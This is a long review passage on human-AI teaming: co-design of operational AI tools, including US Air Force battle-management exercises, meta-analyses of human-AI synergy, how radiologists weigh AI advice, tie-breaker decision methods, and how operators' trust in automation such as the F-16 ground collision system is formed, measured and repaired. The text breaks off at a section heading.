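Co-design involves operators before the division of work is settled. For their framework, published in *iScience* in 2025, Mussi and colleagues held a workshop with representatives of two power grid companies, the German and Swiss railways, and Portugal's air traffic service.

The grid engineers' current work shows why a designer would want them involved. When a power line is close to overload, they look for a remedy by hand and test it in a simulator. The last time to decide on a remedy is the deadline minus the time the remedy takes to work. If a line will disconnect in 20 minutes and a battery needs five minutes to respond, the engineer has 15 minutes to decide, and even an accurate suggestion from an assistant to use the battery is useless after that.

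The railways were exploring two arrangements. In one, the AI reschedules trains by itself while supervisors review its performance and adjust its priorities. In the other, the dispatcher and the AI both propose changes and check each other's proposals. For air traffic, the proposed AI would recommend when to split or merge sectors of airspace. At higher levels of automation, it would make these changes itself, either with the supervisor's consent or in a way that the supervisor could revise afterwards. Mussi and colleagues present these as use cases and research directions, without trial results. They also say that how far human oversight is feasible is still an open question.

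The US Air Force has gone further and built working software this way. Its DASH exercises (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) bring developers together with battle managers, who coordinate aircraft and weapons during combat. In the first exercise, held in 2025, five developer teams had two weeks to write tools that listed possible actions against a target. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that operators worked directly with the developers to refine the tools. Crews handled one scenario unaided and then similar ones with the tools. With the tools, decisions took about a seventh as long on average. The tools also produced three times as many valid solutions, with error rates similar to the humans'. But the aided runs came second, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

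For the second exercise, developers first watched crews work without AI. Their software then matched weapons to targets, and the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that it was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, far more than a crew could check, so much of the benefit depends on how well the software ranks them. A hurried operator could also easily miss errors in AI battle plans. An American general quoted in Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* described these errors as subtle, such as picking the wrong sensor for the weather.

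In the third exercise, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best tool produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of them were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. These figures compare the machine with people, so they cannot show augmentation or synergy. The exercise's director told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately put crews under stress and given them problems outside their normal training (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). The company behind the best tool had reworked all the briefing data so that its software could read it. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

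In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools for all three functions in a larger exercise. Operators looked for flaws in the AI's decisions while developers sat behind them and made changes. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain as saying that the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one assignment a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that the Air Force was still analysing the data in July. Officials also mentioned workload data after a later DASH exercise, but ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* gives no figures.

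### Divisions that change

A division of work that suits an average hour may not suit a quiet night or a storm. Adaptive automation changes the division during the work. For example, the system might start drawing routes when the number of aircraft passes a threshold or the controller's replies slow down, and return the job when traffic thins out, which would give her help when she needs it and practice at other times.

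Johnson and colleagues, who worked on such systems for years, found that the main difficulty is deciding what to adjust and when. The effect of a change on the rest of the work is hard to predict. If the AI takes over the routes when the controller is busiest, she also has to find out which ones it has changed. She and the AI might also each leave the same aircraft to the other. Letting her order the switch avoids surprises, but gives her one more decision to make under pressure.

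In co-learning, the operator and the AI system both change, as does the division of work between them. Mussi and colleagues describe a grid assistant that proposes remedies and learns from the engineer's responses. The engineer tests ideas about the grid, sees evidence for or against them and learns what the assistant does well. Mussi and colleagues say real examples of such systems are still limited.

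An AI that learns from an operator's responses can learn the operator's mistakes. In the knee MRI data, the AI was right in most of the cases where radiologists overruled it, so an AI that treated each rejection as a correction would usually have learned the wrong answer. Confirmed outcomes, where available, would be safer to learn from. Frequent updates also make the operator's knowledge out of date, since an engineer who has learned where the assistant fails may have to learn it again after the next update.

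### Teammate or tool?

Shneiderman, who objects to calling AI a teammate, holds that designers can make a system highly automated and still leave people firmly in control. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure, but the photographer frames the picture, sees a preview and decides when to press the button. On this view, designers should give operators previews, ways to undo an action, and records of what the system did, and people should remain responsible.

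Researchers on the other side, including Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, want machines that work "less like tools and more like teammates". Their case is strongest for machines that keep acting when nobody is watching. Unlike a camera, which takes a picture only when someone presses the button, software that reroutes aircraft for an hour makes many changes while the controller is looking elsewhere. It therefore has to signal what it is doing and fit in with her plans.

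In practice the two sides ask for many of the same features. A controller who can observe, predict and direct the software has most of the control that Shneiderman wants. The two sides disagree more seriously about whether the machine should assess the operator. ITA's designers envisage an AI that allocates work using its own table of what its human partner can and will do, a form of artificial trust. With a tool in Shneiderman's sense, the operator would decide how to allocate the work.

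The DASH results don't settle the dispute. One officer called the software "digital teammates", but it mostly produced options for people to choose from, which a good tool could do equally well.

### Tests against ordinary design

None of these projects has shown that its design method produces better decisions than ordinary design on the same task. Coactive design came closest to a test in a 2013 robotics competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which 26 teams from eight countries controlled a simulated robot through three disaster-response tasks. Johnson's team, which used the method, came first. This is encouraging, but the teams also differed in software, staff and experience, so the win doesn't show how much the method helped.

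Centeio Jorge and colleagues tested two ingredients of ITA. Seventy-two people, most with technical backgrounds, worked with virtual robots to carry victims to safety in a simple computer simulation. Some plans took account of which tasks the person wanted to do. Participants preferred these plans, but the plans had no significant effect on trust or the perceived smoothness of the teamwork, both of which were high throughout. Half the participants could also change the division of tasks before the mission started, and this improved human performance. The experiment gives some support for letting operators influence how tasks are divided, at least in a low-stakes simulation.

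DASH can't yet show how much co-design itself helps either, because it has published no comparison with tools built without operators. Its format would suit such a test, in which the Air Force could randomly assign some developers to work beside operators and give the others only a written brief, then have new crews use all the tools in random order. Scoring the crews alone, the tools alone and the two together would show whether the operators' involvement had improved the decisions crews make with the tools or only the tools themselves.

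## Experiments on joint decisions

Most experiments on human-AI pairs can't show synergy, because they don't test the AI by itself. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the October 2026 run of *AutoAnalysis*, a self-updating meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, did so. The meta-analysis found an average augmentation of 0.53 but an average synergy of −0.35.

Both averages are values of Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose 20 people with AI average 75 on a test, 20 people without it average 70, and the standard deviation is 10. The difference of 5 divided by 10 is 0.5. This ratio is slightly too high in small samples, so Hedges' g corrects it to 0.49. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI outscores about 70% of people working alone.

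Dividing a gain by the standard deviation lets researchers pool results for diagnoses, essays and completion times, but the resulting figure doesn't show how large the gain is in practice. The same five-point gain would give a figure of 2.5 if the standard deviation were 2.

The negative synergy figure is fairly robust. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to −0.18, and the average is still −0.20 without outlying experiments. The augmentation figure may be somewhat too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, a pattern that can arise when small studies with unremarkable results go unpublished. The researchers made only small checks of their AI agents' work. An auditing agent built on another company's model found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 sampled papers.

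### When the human starts ahead

In an earlier analysis done by hand, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the same team pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Augmentation averaged 0.64 and synergy −0.23. The two pools share almost no studies and the earlier one contains mostly older kinds of AI, so positive augmentation and negative synergy have now appeared together with two quite different technologies.

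In the 2024 data, the result depended heavily on who was better alone. Synergy averaged +0.46 where the human was better and −0.54 where the AI was. One study in the pool shows the contrast well, because it used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| | Classifying birds in photographs | Spotting fake hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 81% right | 55% right |
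| AI alone | 73% right | 73% right |
| Human with AI | 90% right | 69% right |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. However, the difference in results is also partly due to how well the human did alone. The AI's help added 14 points on hotel reviews and only 9 on birds, but on hotel reviews the human started 18 points behind the AI, so the two together still scored 4 points below the AI alone.

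A rough calculation still supports their suggestion. It assumes that human and AI errors were unrelated and that people kept every answer they shared with the AI. On those assumptions, the people classifying birds could usually tell which answer to use when they disagreed with the AI. They settled about 86% of these disagreements correctly, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves. The people reading reviews settled about 60% correctly and would have done better by always following the AI, which would have settled 69%.

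### Division of labour and explanations

In the 2026 data, dividing the labour was associated with better results, with a p-value of 0.005 for augmentation and 0.031 for synergy. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect, but only three of its experiments had assigned separate subtasks in advance, so it had little chance of detecting one.

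Explanations made no significant difference in 2024 but were associated with larger augmentation in 2026 (p = 0.002). One possible reason is that the explanations have changed. In older experiments they were often highlighted words or heat maps, while a language model can write out an argument. Nobody has tested whether this accounts for the difference.

None of these associations shows cause and effect. Suppose that the experiments with explanations mostly used a strong AI for diagnosis, and those without mostly used a weaker one for creative writing. Augmentation would then be larger with explanations even if nobody read them. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately, so their analysis cannot separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. They also did not correct for the number of features tested. If a researcher tests twenty irrelevant features, about one should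 have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The link between division of labour and synergy is therefore tentative, though worth testing further.

Better evidence comes from experiments in which people do the same task with and without explanations. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed several in *Beyond AI advice*. Dermatologists looking for skin cancer were no more accurate when the AI explained its advice than when it gave advice without an explanation. Across all the datasets that included explanations, they did not consistently help people tell right advice from wrong.

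### Why good predictions did not help radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied what people do with advice. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients, and independently varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's estimated probability of each abnormality and whether they saw the clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI never saw the history.

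In one version of the experiment, each radiologist read 60 patients' cases, 15 under each of the four conditions. In another, each read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats so that their memory of the cases would fade. In a third, they read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. Most chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers scored every reading against the pooled opinion of five chest specialists.

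The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates towards the AI's but did not improve their readings on average. The predictions helped when the AI was very confident and hurt when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain and hurt those who were confident. Seeing the clinical history did improve readings, but the five specialists had also seen it, which may have favoured radiologists who had the same information.

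Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologists' reasoning with a formula based on odds:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is if the abnormality is present than if it is absent. An ideal reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own (d), and would count the AI's evidence only for what it adds to their own. In the model that best fitted the radiologists, they gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own (b was smaller than d) and treated it as independent of what they had already seen in the same image.

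People who give advice too little weight can still be harmed by it. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of patients have a certain abnormality, and a radiologist who has noticed a faint shadow puts the chance at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI estimates 40% because of the same shadow. Relative to the 10% starting point, that estimate is evidence of strength 6. The radiologist should stay at 20%, because the AI has added no new information. Counting the shadow twice at full weight would take her to 60%. Giving the AI half weight (b = 0.5) would take her to 38%, still nearly twice the correct figure.

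Agarwal and colleagues show that if underweighting were the only mistake, the advice would still improve diagnoses. The harm comes from double-counting, the same correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues built into their theory.

Given how these radiologists used the advice, the best policy was to send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own reading, many more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI. The AI dates from 2019, and a newer system would change how cases should be divided between the AI and radiologists. But a more accurate system that reads the same image would not by itself stop radiologists from counting the same evidence twice, once in their own reading and once in the AI's prediction.

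### Sorting cases by confidence

If people handle advice badly, a computer could choose whose answer to use. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this on questions that ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deceptive AI systems. They collected 1,886 questions and dropped one set on which the AI was almost always right. More than 420 laypeople and GPT-5-mini, a small model that Byun and Wilder had also tested, answered the questions. They used part of the data to learn how confidence related to accuracy, then wrote rules that gave a question to the humans when the AI's confidence was low.

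On the 952 test questions, the AI alone got 68.9% right, the humans' majority vote 49.9%, and the best combination 69.3%. The combination's gain over the AI alone was 0.4 points, or about four questions. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the true gain may have been zero.

Dividing the questions between the humans and the AI could have improved accuracy only slightly, because the humans were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of them. Even a perfect division would have reached only about 78%. Confidence was also a poor guide to which questions the humans would get right and the AI wrong. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

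Xu and colleagues then tried two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's main answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The researchers call this overreliance, but people did no worse overall when the AI was wrong. The suggestions mostly helped when they included the correct answer, and they did not make people better at catching the AI's mistakes.

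In the second, the AI split each question into smaller ones and passed on those it was unsure about. This raised scores by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered them by 42 on graduate-level science. It didn't help with detecting deception. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the AI produced subtasks about gardening, so nobody had to consider whether the AI in the conversation was being deceptive. Dividing the work therefore helps only if whoever divides it keeps track of the original question. Experts might have done much better than these laypeople, particularly on the science.

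### Keeping the two judgements apart

*Beyond AI advice* tested another way to keep people from using AI advice badly. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and their answer is final if they agree. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 judgements on skin cancer, colonoscopies, deepfake videos, hotel reviews and other material. They calculated what every possible pair of unaided people would have decided together with the AI. The tie-breaker method beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average.

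The gain comes from what happens when the first person and the AI disagree. Applied to 100 typical cases, their average rates give roughly these numbers:

| Kind of disagreement | Cases | Right after advice | Right after a tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21 | 7 | 15 |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 34 | 17 | 21 |

People who received advice usually stuck to their own answer. This protected them when the advice was wrong, but more often it led them to reject correct advice, because the AI was right in most disagreements. Tie-breakers had no earlier answer to defend, but they sided with a mistaken AI more than half the time, since people often get the same cases wrong as an AI does. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), an earlier paper on the method, likewise found that its success seems to depend on human and AI decisions being uncorrelated.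 Asking for separate judgements does not guarantee this. Byun and Wilder found that prompts did little to make a model's errors differ from people's, and suggested that developers may have to change how they train models.

The method doesn't always produce synergy. In datasets where advised people did worse than the AI alone, the tie-breaker only narrowed the gap. The method also needs people who are competent at the task. On the hotel reviews, where people scored 51%, it did worse than explained advice in three of the seven versions tested.

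The comparison also somewhat favours the tie-breaker method, which uses a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. A fairer comparison would let the advised person consult a colleague in the same share of cases. In breast screening programmes where two radiologists already read every examination, however, the tie-breaker method would reduce the work. A clinic could also reserve its most senior doctor for the disagreements, where Berger and colleagues found that a strong second reader helped most. But real tie-breakers would know that they see only disputed cases, which could change how they read them.

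When only one person is available, a designer can still choose whether that person sees the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. Asking for the person's answer first keeps it independent, which is also the aim of prompts that force people to think first, but people may then defend what they have said. A proper test would assign the two orders at random. One of the ten datasets came from such an experiment, in which laypeople predicted whether offenders would be rearrested, but Berger and colleagues used only the group that answered first, so their figures don't show which order is better. Agarwal and colleagues found that order didn't affect diagnostic quality, but they tested the order in which radiologists went through the experimental conditions, not whether radiologists saw advice before or after first looking at the same X-ray.

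A designer can also withhold the AI's verdict and show only the evidence, such as search results for a claim that somebody is checking. An AI that selects the evidence can still steer the person who reads it. According to Xu and colleagues, a 2025 fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues achieved synergy by combining human and AI ratings and giving people targeted assistance, while just showing people the model's output often did not help. The radiologist experiment fits this pattern, since the clinical history came without a verdict and improved the readings, though the new information in the history may matter more than the missing verdict.

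### A chance to learn

People may use AI badly in experiments because they never find out when it is wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis to see what participants could have learned. The typical study gave participants one session of about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies told them which answers were correct.

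Average synergy was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its advice, with average synergy of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can check them against what turned out to be true.

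This is plausible, but the evidence is of the same kind as for the links with division of labour. None of the 74 papers randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The figure of +0.30 comes from 24 comparisons, with a plausible range of −0.18 to +0.48. The direction of the results stayed the same when the researchers allowed for other features of the studies, one at a time.

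The rearrest experiment offers a small further test. Participants learned the true outcome for their first 14 offenders before the AI's predictions appeared, and the tie-breaker method still beat advice. But this feedback could teach them only about the offenders, because they had not yet seen any of the AI's mistakes. In three studies that published case-by-case data, people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from. Following a better AI more often brings a pair closer to the AI's level. To do better than the AI, people must also learn which kinds of case it gets wrong, and 30 cases contain few AI errors to learn from.

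The experiments probably underestimate how well trained pairs could perform with prompt, accurate feedback. It is less clear whether they underestimate how pairs perform in ordinary workplaces, where such feedback is often missing. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a shadow was cancer, and for many chest abnormalities no test will ever confirm the diagnosis.

### When the AI alone is far ahead

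In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* in which an AI system was far better at diagnosis than the doctors it might one day advise. *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) describes how the simulated cases work. The system starts with a brief summary and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second program answers from the patient's file and makes up a realistic test result if the file has none. A third program scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

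IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that Microsoft's system was right on 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The underlying model accounted for most of the lead. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% on the difficult cases without Microsoft's software for coordinating several simulated doctors.

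The physicians worked alone, with reference materials but without the AI or the specialists who would normally see such patients. The study compared the AI with physicians, so it can't show whether a physician using the AI would have done better than either alone.

A rough calculation shows how hard that would be. If the errors on the difficult cases were unrelated, only the doctor would be right in about 6% of cases, and only the AI in about 53%. Someone who always knew whose diagnosis to use would reach 89%. But when only one of the two was right, it would be the AI almost nine times out of ten, so a doctor who overruled it would need to pick out the exceptions well enough to be right more often than not. If the errors overlapped, there would be even less to gain. In Xu and colleagues' data, the humans were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, compared with about 15% if their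 errors had been unrelated.

This calculation assumes that the doctor only chooses between two diagnoses. The simulation supplied any fact in the file on request, but in a clinic somebody has to examine the patient and notice what is worth recording. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray. A persistent cough suggests pneumonia, while the absence of one makes cancer more likely. An AI that receives only the image can't use this information to distinguish between them.

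However, doctors don't necessarily do better than AI when tests use real records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes an earlier study in *Science*. The study included actual emergency cases from a Boston hospital, and there too an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors.

Lapid reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* that the Microsoft team plans to test its system next on patients in the same hospital's emergency waiting room. To find out what the doctors contribute, the researchers would need to compare doctors who use the system's advice with doctors who only examine the patients and leave the diagnosis to the system.

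## Experiments and surveys on operators' trust in autonomous control

An autonomous control system acts before its operator can question the decision, whereas a doctor can question an AI's diagnosis before treating anyone. The operator therefore has to decide in advance whether to leave the system in charge. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is an extreme case. It takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot may have blacked out in a hard turn or lost track of which way is up. Pilots can switch the system off, so it can protect them only if they trust it enough to leave it on.

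### What trust rests on

Lee and See divide the grounds for trusting a system into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its past record. Process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. A pilot who has watched Auto-GCAS pull out of test dives knows about its performance. A pilot who knows that it activates only at almost the last moment understands something of its process, and one who knows that it is a rescue system rather than a combat aid understands its purpose. Trust based on only one of these grounds tends to be fragile. For example, a pilot who knew only the system's record could not make sense of a recovery that came later than expected.

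Lee and See illustrate calibration with a graph of the operator's trust against the system's capability. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where the two match. Over-trust lies above the diagonal and leads to misuse, as when pilots dive lower than before because they expect the system to pull out. Distrust lies below it and leads to disuse, as when pilots switch the system off.

Calibrated trust doesn't guarantee good decisions. The National Academies committee cites experiments in which it did not improve performance. Knowing when to doubt the machine helps little if the operator would fail on the same cases. It can also make sense for operators to leave a task to a machine that does it worse than they would, if this frees them for something more important.

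In a 2015 review also called *Trust in Automation*, Hoff and Bashir divide trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as workload and the operator's self-confidence that day. Learned trust comes from experience with the system or from what the operator has heard about it.

People's general tendency to trust machines seems to affect what they say more than what they do. In an experiment in Yang, Schemanske and Searle's *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people with a stronger tendency still gave a decision aid higher ratings after 40 trials with it. But *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which this tendency did not predict whether people relied on an AI. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency caught 53.4%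 of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. An employer who screened out trusting applicants might therefore lose some of the people who are better at catching failures.

### Measuring trust

In the best-known questionnaire, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, people rate how much they agree with twelve statements. Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the automated decision aid", and five express suspicion or wariness. Researchers often combine the ratings into one score, which assumes that distrust is the absence of trust. The National Academies committee cites evidence that the two are related but separate attitudes. For example, a pilot could find Auto-GCAS dependable and still be wary of it near the ground.

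The scores don't have natural units either. Yang and colleagues measured trust in two ways at the end of their experiment. Among people whose aid was right 80% of the time, average trust was 74 out of 100 on a simple slider but 54 on the Jian questionnaire. Neither score can be compared with the 80% to tell whether trust was calibrated.

Behaviour is harder to measure than survey answers, but it shows more directly how people rely on a system. Researchers can count how often people accept advice that contradicts their own first answer, or how often they check on a machine. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as reduced monitoring. Its mathematical model, which uses no data on real users, has users choose how often to check an AI and developers choose whether to pay for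 safety. In the model, safe systems become widespread only if penalties for unsafe ones exceed the extra cost of safety and checking is easy enough for users to do occasionally.

A trust game measures a player's willingness to risk loss by having them choose how many points to give a partner, who may not return a good share. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) used both a trust game and ratings with 2,400 people in six countries. They varied how humanlike a chatbot was, for example by giving it a name, a warmer tone and less regular response times.

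People found the most humanlike version more human than the most machine-like one and sent it more messages, but they entrusted both with almost the same number of points (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations). Trust ratings rose in Brazil and fell in Japan for some of the humanlike versions, but these results are tentative because only about 100 people in each country used each version. The conversations were about everyday subjects such as food, so they are weak evidence of how people would treat a humanlike autopilot.

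### When ratings and behaviour disagree

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found a wide gap between the two kinds of measure. In their first experiment, 123 students answered science and logic questions, then discussed five of them with an advisor. The advisor was a language model, though the instructions didn't mention this. For one group, it argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the right answer after each one.

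The advisor had been wrong in all four earlier conversations, and these students noticed. At the end, they rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7. Yet in the fifth conversation, 61% of them had switched to its answer on a question they had been unsure about. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, so the advisor still had a sizeable effect.

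An advisor's good record could also lead students to trust a wrong answer. When an advisor that had been right four times argued for a false answer, it persuaded students in 96% of cases.

Jones and colleagues report that feedback made a large difference across their experiments. People who were told the right answers followed a reliably correct AI 67% of the time and a reliably wrong one 21% of the time. People who got no feedback followed the correct AI 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. Some experiments ended with questions that people felt sure about, which probably explains why 21% is so much lower than the 61% in the first experiment.

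Pooling participants from different groups can also create a misleading link between trust and reliance. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between trust in the AI and agreement with its advice across all participants. But within each of the three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation, people who trusted the AI more tended to agree with it less (correlations of −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The positive correlation probably arose because the groups that trusted the AI more on average also agreed with it more.

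Convenience is one reason people rely on things they distrust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said AI tends to invent facts and is weak at mathematics, but they used it heavily. They trusted human experts more than AI but consulted them less, partly because of social barriers to asking, so greater trust in their teachers alone might not have led them to seek more help from them.

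### How trust rises and falls

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray published an experiment in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. As Yang and colleagues describe it, each participant controlled two pumps and a heater, any of which could run automatically or by hand. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each trial. A pump developed a fault on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

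Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that a fault affected operators' trust over several trials, so trust lagged behind the machine's condition. When choosing between manual and automatic control of the pumps, operators weighed their trust in the automatic controllers against confidence in their own manual control. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing bias towards manual or automatic control explained between 61% and 87% of the variation in use of the automatic controllers.

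Yang and colleagues had 75 people try to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. After each of 40 trials, participants marked their trust in the aid on a scale from 0 to 100. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, depending on whether the person had been right, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

Rounded versions of these figures give a simple rule:

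- If the system is right, add 1.5 to trust.
- If the system is wrong, subtract 4.5.

Suppose an operator starts at 70 and the system fails on the fourth and ninth of ten trials:

| Trial | System | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 71.5 |
| 2 | Right | 73.0 |
| 3 | Right | 74.5 |
| 4 | Wrong | 70.0 |
| 5 | Right | 71.5 |
| 6 | Right | 73.0 |
| 7 | Right | 74.5 |
| 8 | Right | 76.0 |
| 9 | Wrong | 71.5 |
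| 10 | Right | 73.0 |

Eight successes add 12 points and two failures remove 9, so trust ends 3 points higher. One more failure would have left it at 67. Under this rule, trust grows only if the system is right more than three times as often as it is wrong.

The rule would eventually raise trust in a good system above 100, whereas real trust levels off. It also ignores whether good performance comes before or after bad, but Lee and See report that a system that starts badly and improves earns less trust than one that starts well.

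Even an unbiased learner would respond more to failures than to successes, although researchers often describe this difference as a bias. Suppose trust were just a running estimate of how often an aid is right, and the estimate had settled near 80%. A success would move it part of the way to 100%, which is 20 points away. A failure would move it the same fraction of the way to 0%, which is 80 points away. A failure would therefore change trust four times as much as a success, which is more than the threefold difference in the rule.

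Better evidence of bias comes from comparing cases in which the aid made the same error. When the aid was wrong and the person had started with the right answer, trust fell by 5.0 points if the person switched and got the question wrong, but by only 3.7 if the person ignored the advice. Operators may therefore be too forgiving of near misses, in which they happen to catch the machine's mistake.

### Repairing trust

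Trust can recover after a fault, but the operator has to see the system working. Lee and See point out that this is difficult with automation that carries out actions. A radiologist who distrusts an AI's marks can still see them and notice when they improve, but an operator who distrusts an automatic pump and runs it by hand gets no evidence that engineers have fixed it. Small differences in early trust can therefore grow, until one operator routinely uses automatic control and another uses manual.

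Designers have also tried to repair trust with apologies, explanations and promises to do better. The results are inconsistent, and *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (Pak and Rovira, 2023) proposes an explanation. If the system is still faulty, an apology that restores operators' trust makes that trust less well calibrated.

Lee and See report that people will use faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance, and that a small unpredictable error damages trust more than a large constant one. An operator can correct for a constant error, such as a pump that always runs 10% too fast.

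### Fighter pilots and a system that takes over

Auto-GCAS needed the trust of pilots, who dislike giving up control. For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots who had experience with the system. The pilots' main concern was false alarms, because an unnecessary pull-up could ruin a mission.

The engineers measured how late an automatic pull-up must come for pilots not to find it a nuisance. Pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions, pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort, and then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The engineers called the time between that limit and the last moment the aircraft could still clear the ground the "nuisance budget". If the system pulls up within that time, a pilot who is awake would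 already have done so. Earlier warning systems used height above the ground instead, and their warnings could not help an unconscious pilot.

The test pilots gave other reasons for trusting the system. They had seen it work in tests, and its designers expected it to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash in past records. It pulls up with the wings level, as pilots are trained to do. Two arrowheads on the display also move towards each other as the system gets closer to taking over, so the manoeuvre does not surprise the pilot.

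Those arrowheads could also encourage misuse. They show how close the aircraft is to the limit, so a pilot could use them to fly lower in combat than before. Lyons and colleagues raise this possibility but did not observe it. Their sample is also favourable, since test pilots know a system far better than most of its later users.

Hickey, in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, surveyed 142 operational F-16 pilots shortly after the Air Force introduced the system in 2014. Pilots who found it more useful reported using it more, while ease of use mattered less. The same questionnaire measured both usefulness and use, so a pilot who liked the system may have given high marks throughout.

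*Distrust of Automation* (2017), a presentation cleared for release by the US Air Force, argues that distrust of automation often kills people, citing the long delay in introducing Auto-GCAS. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* reports that the system was later credited with saving an F-16 over Syria. Crashes that do not happen are hard to count, so the harm from too little trust is easy to overlook.

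### Following a faulty robot

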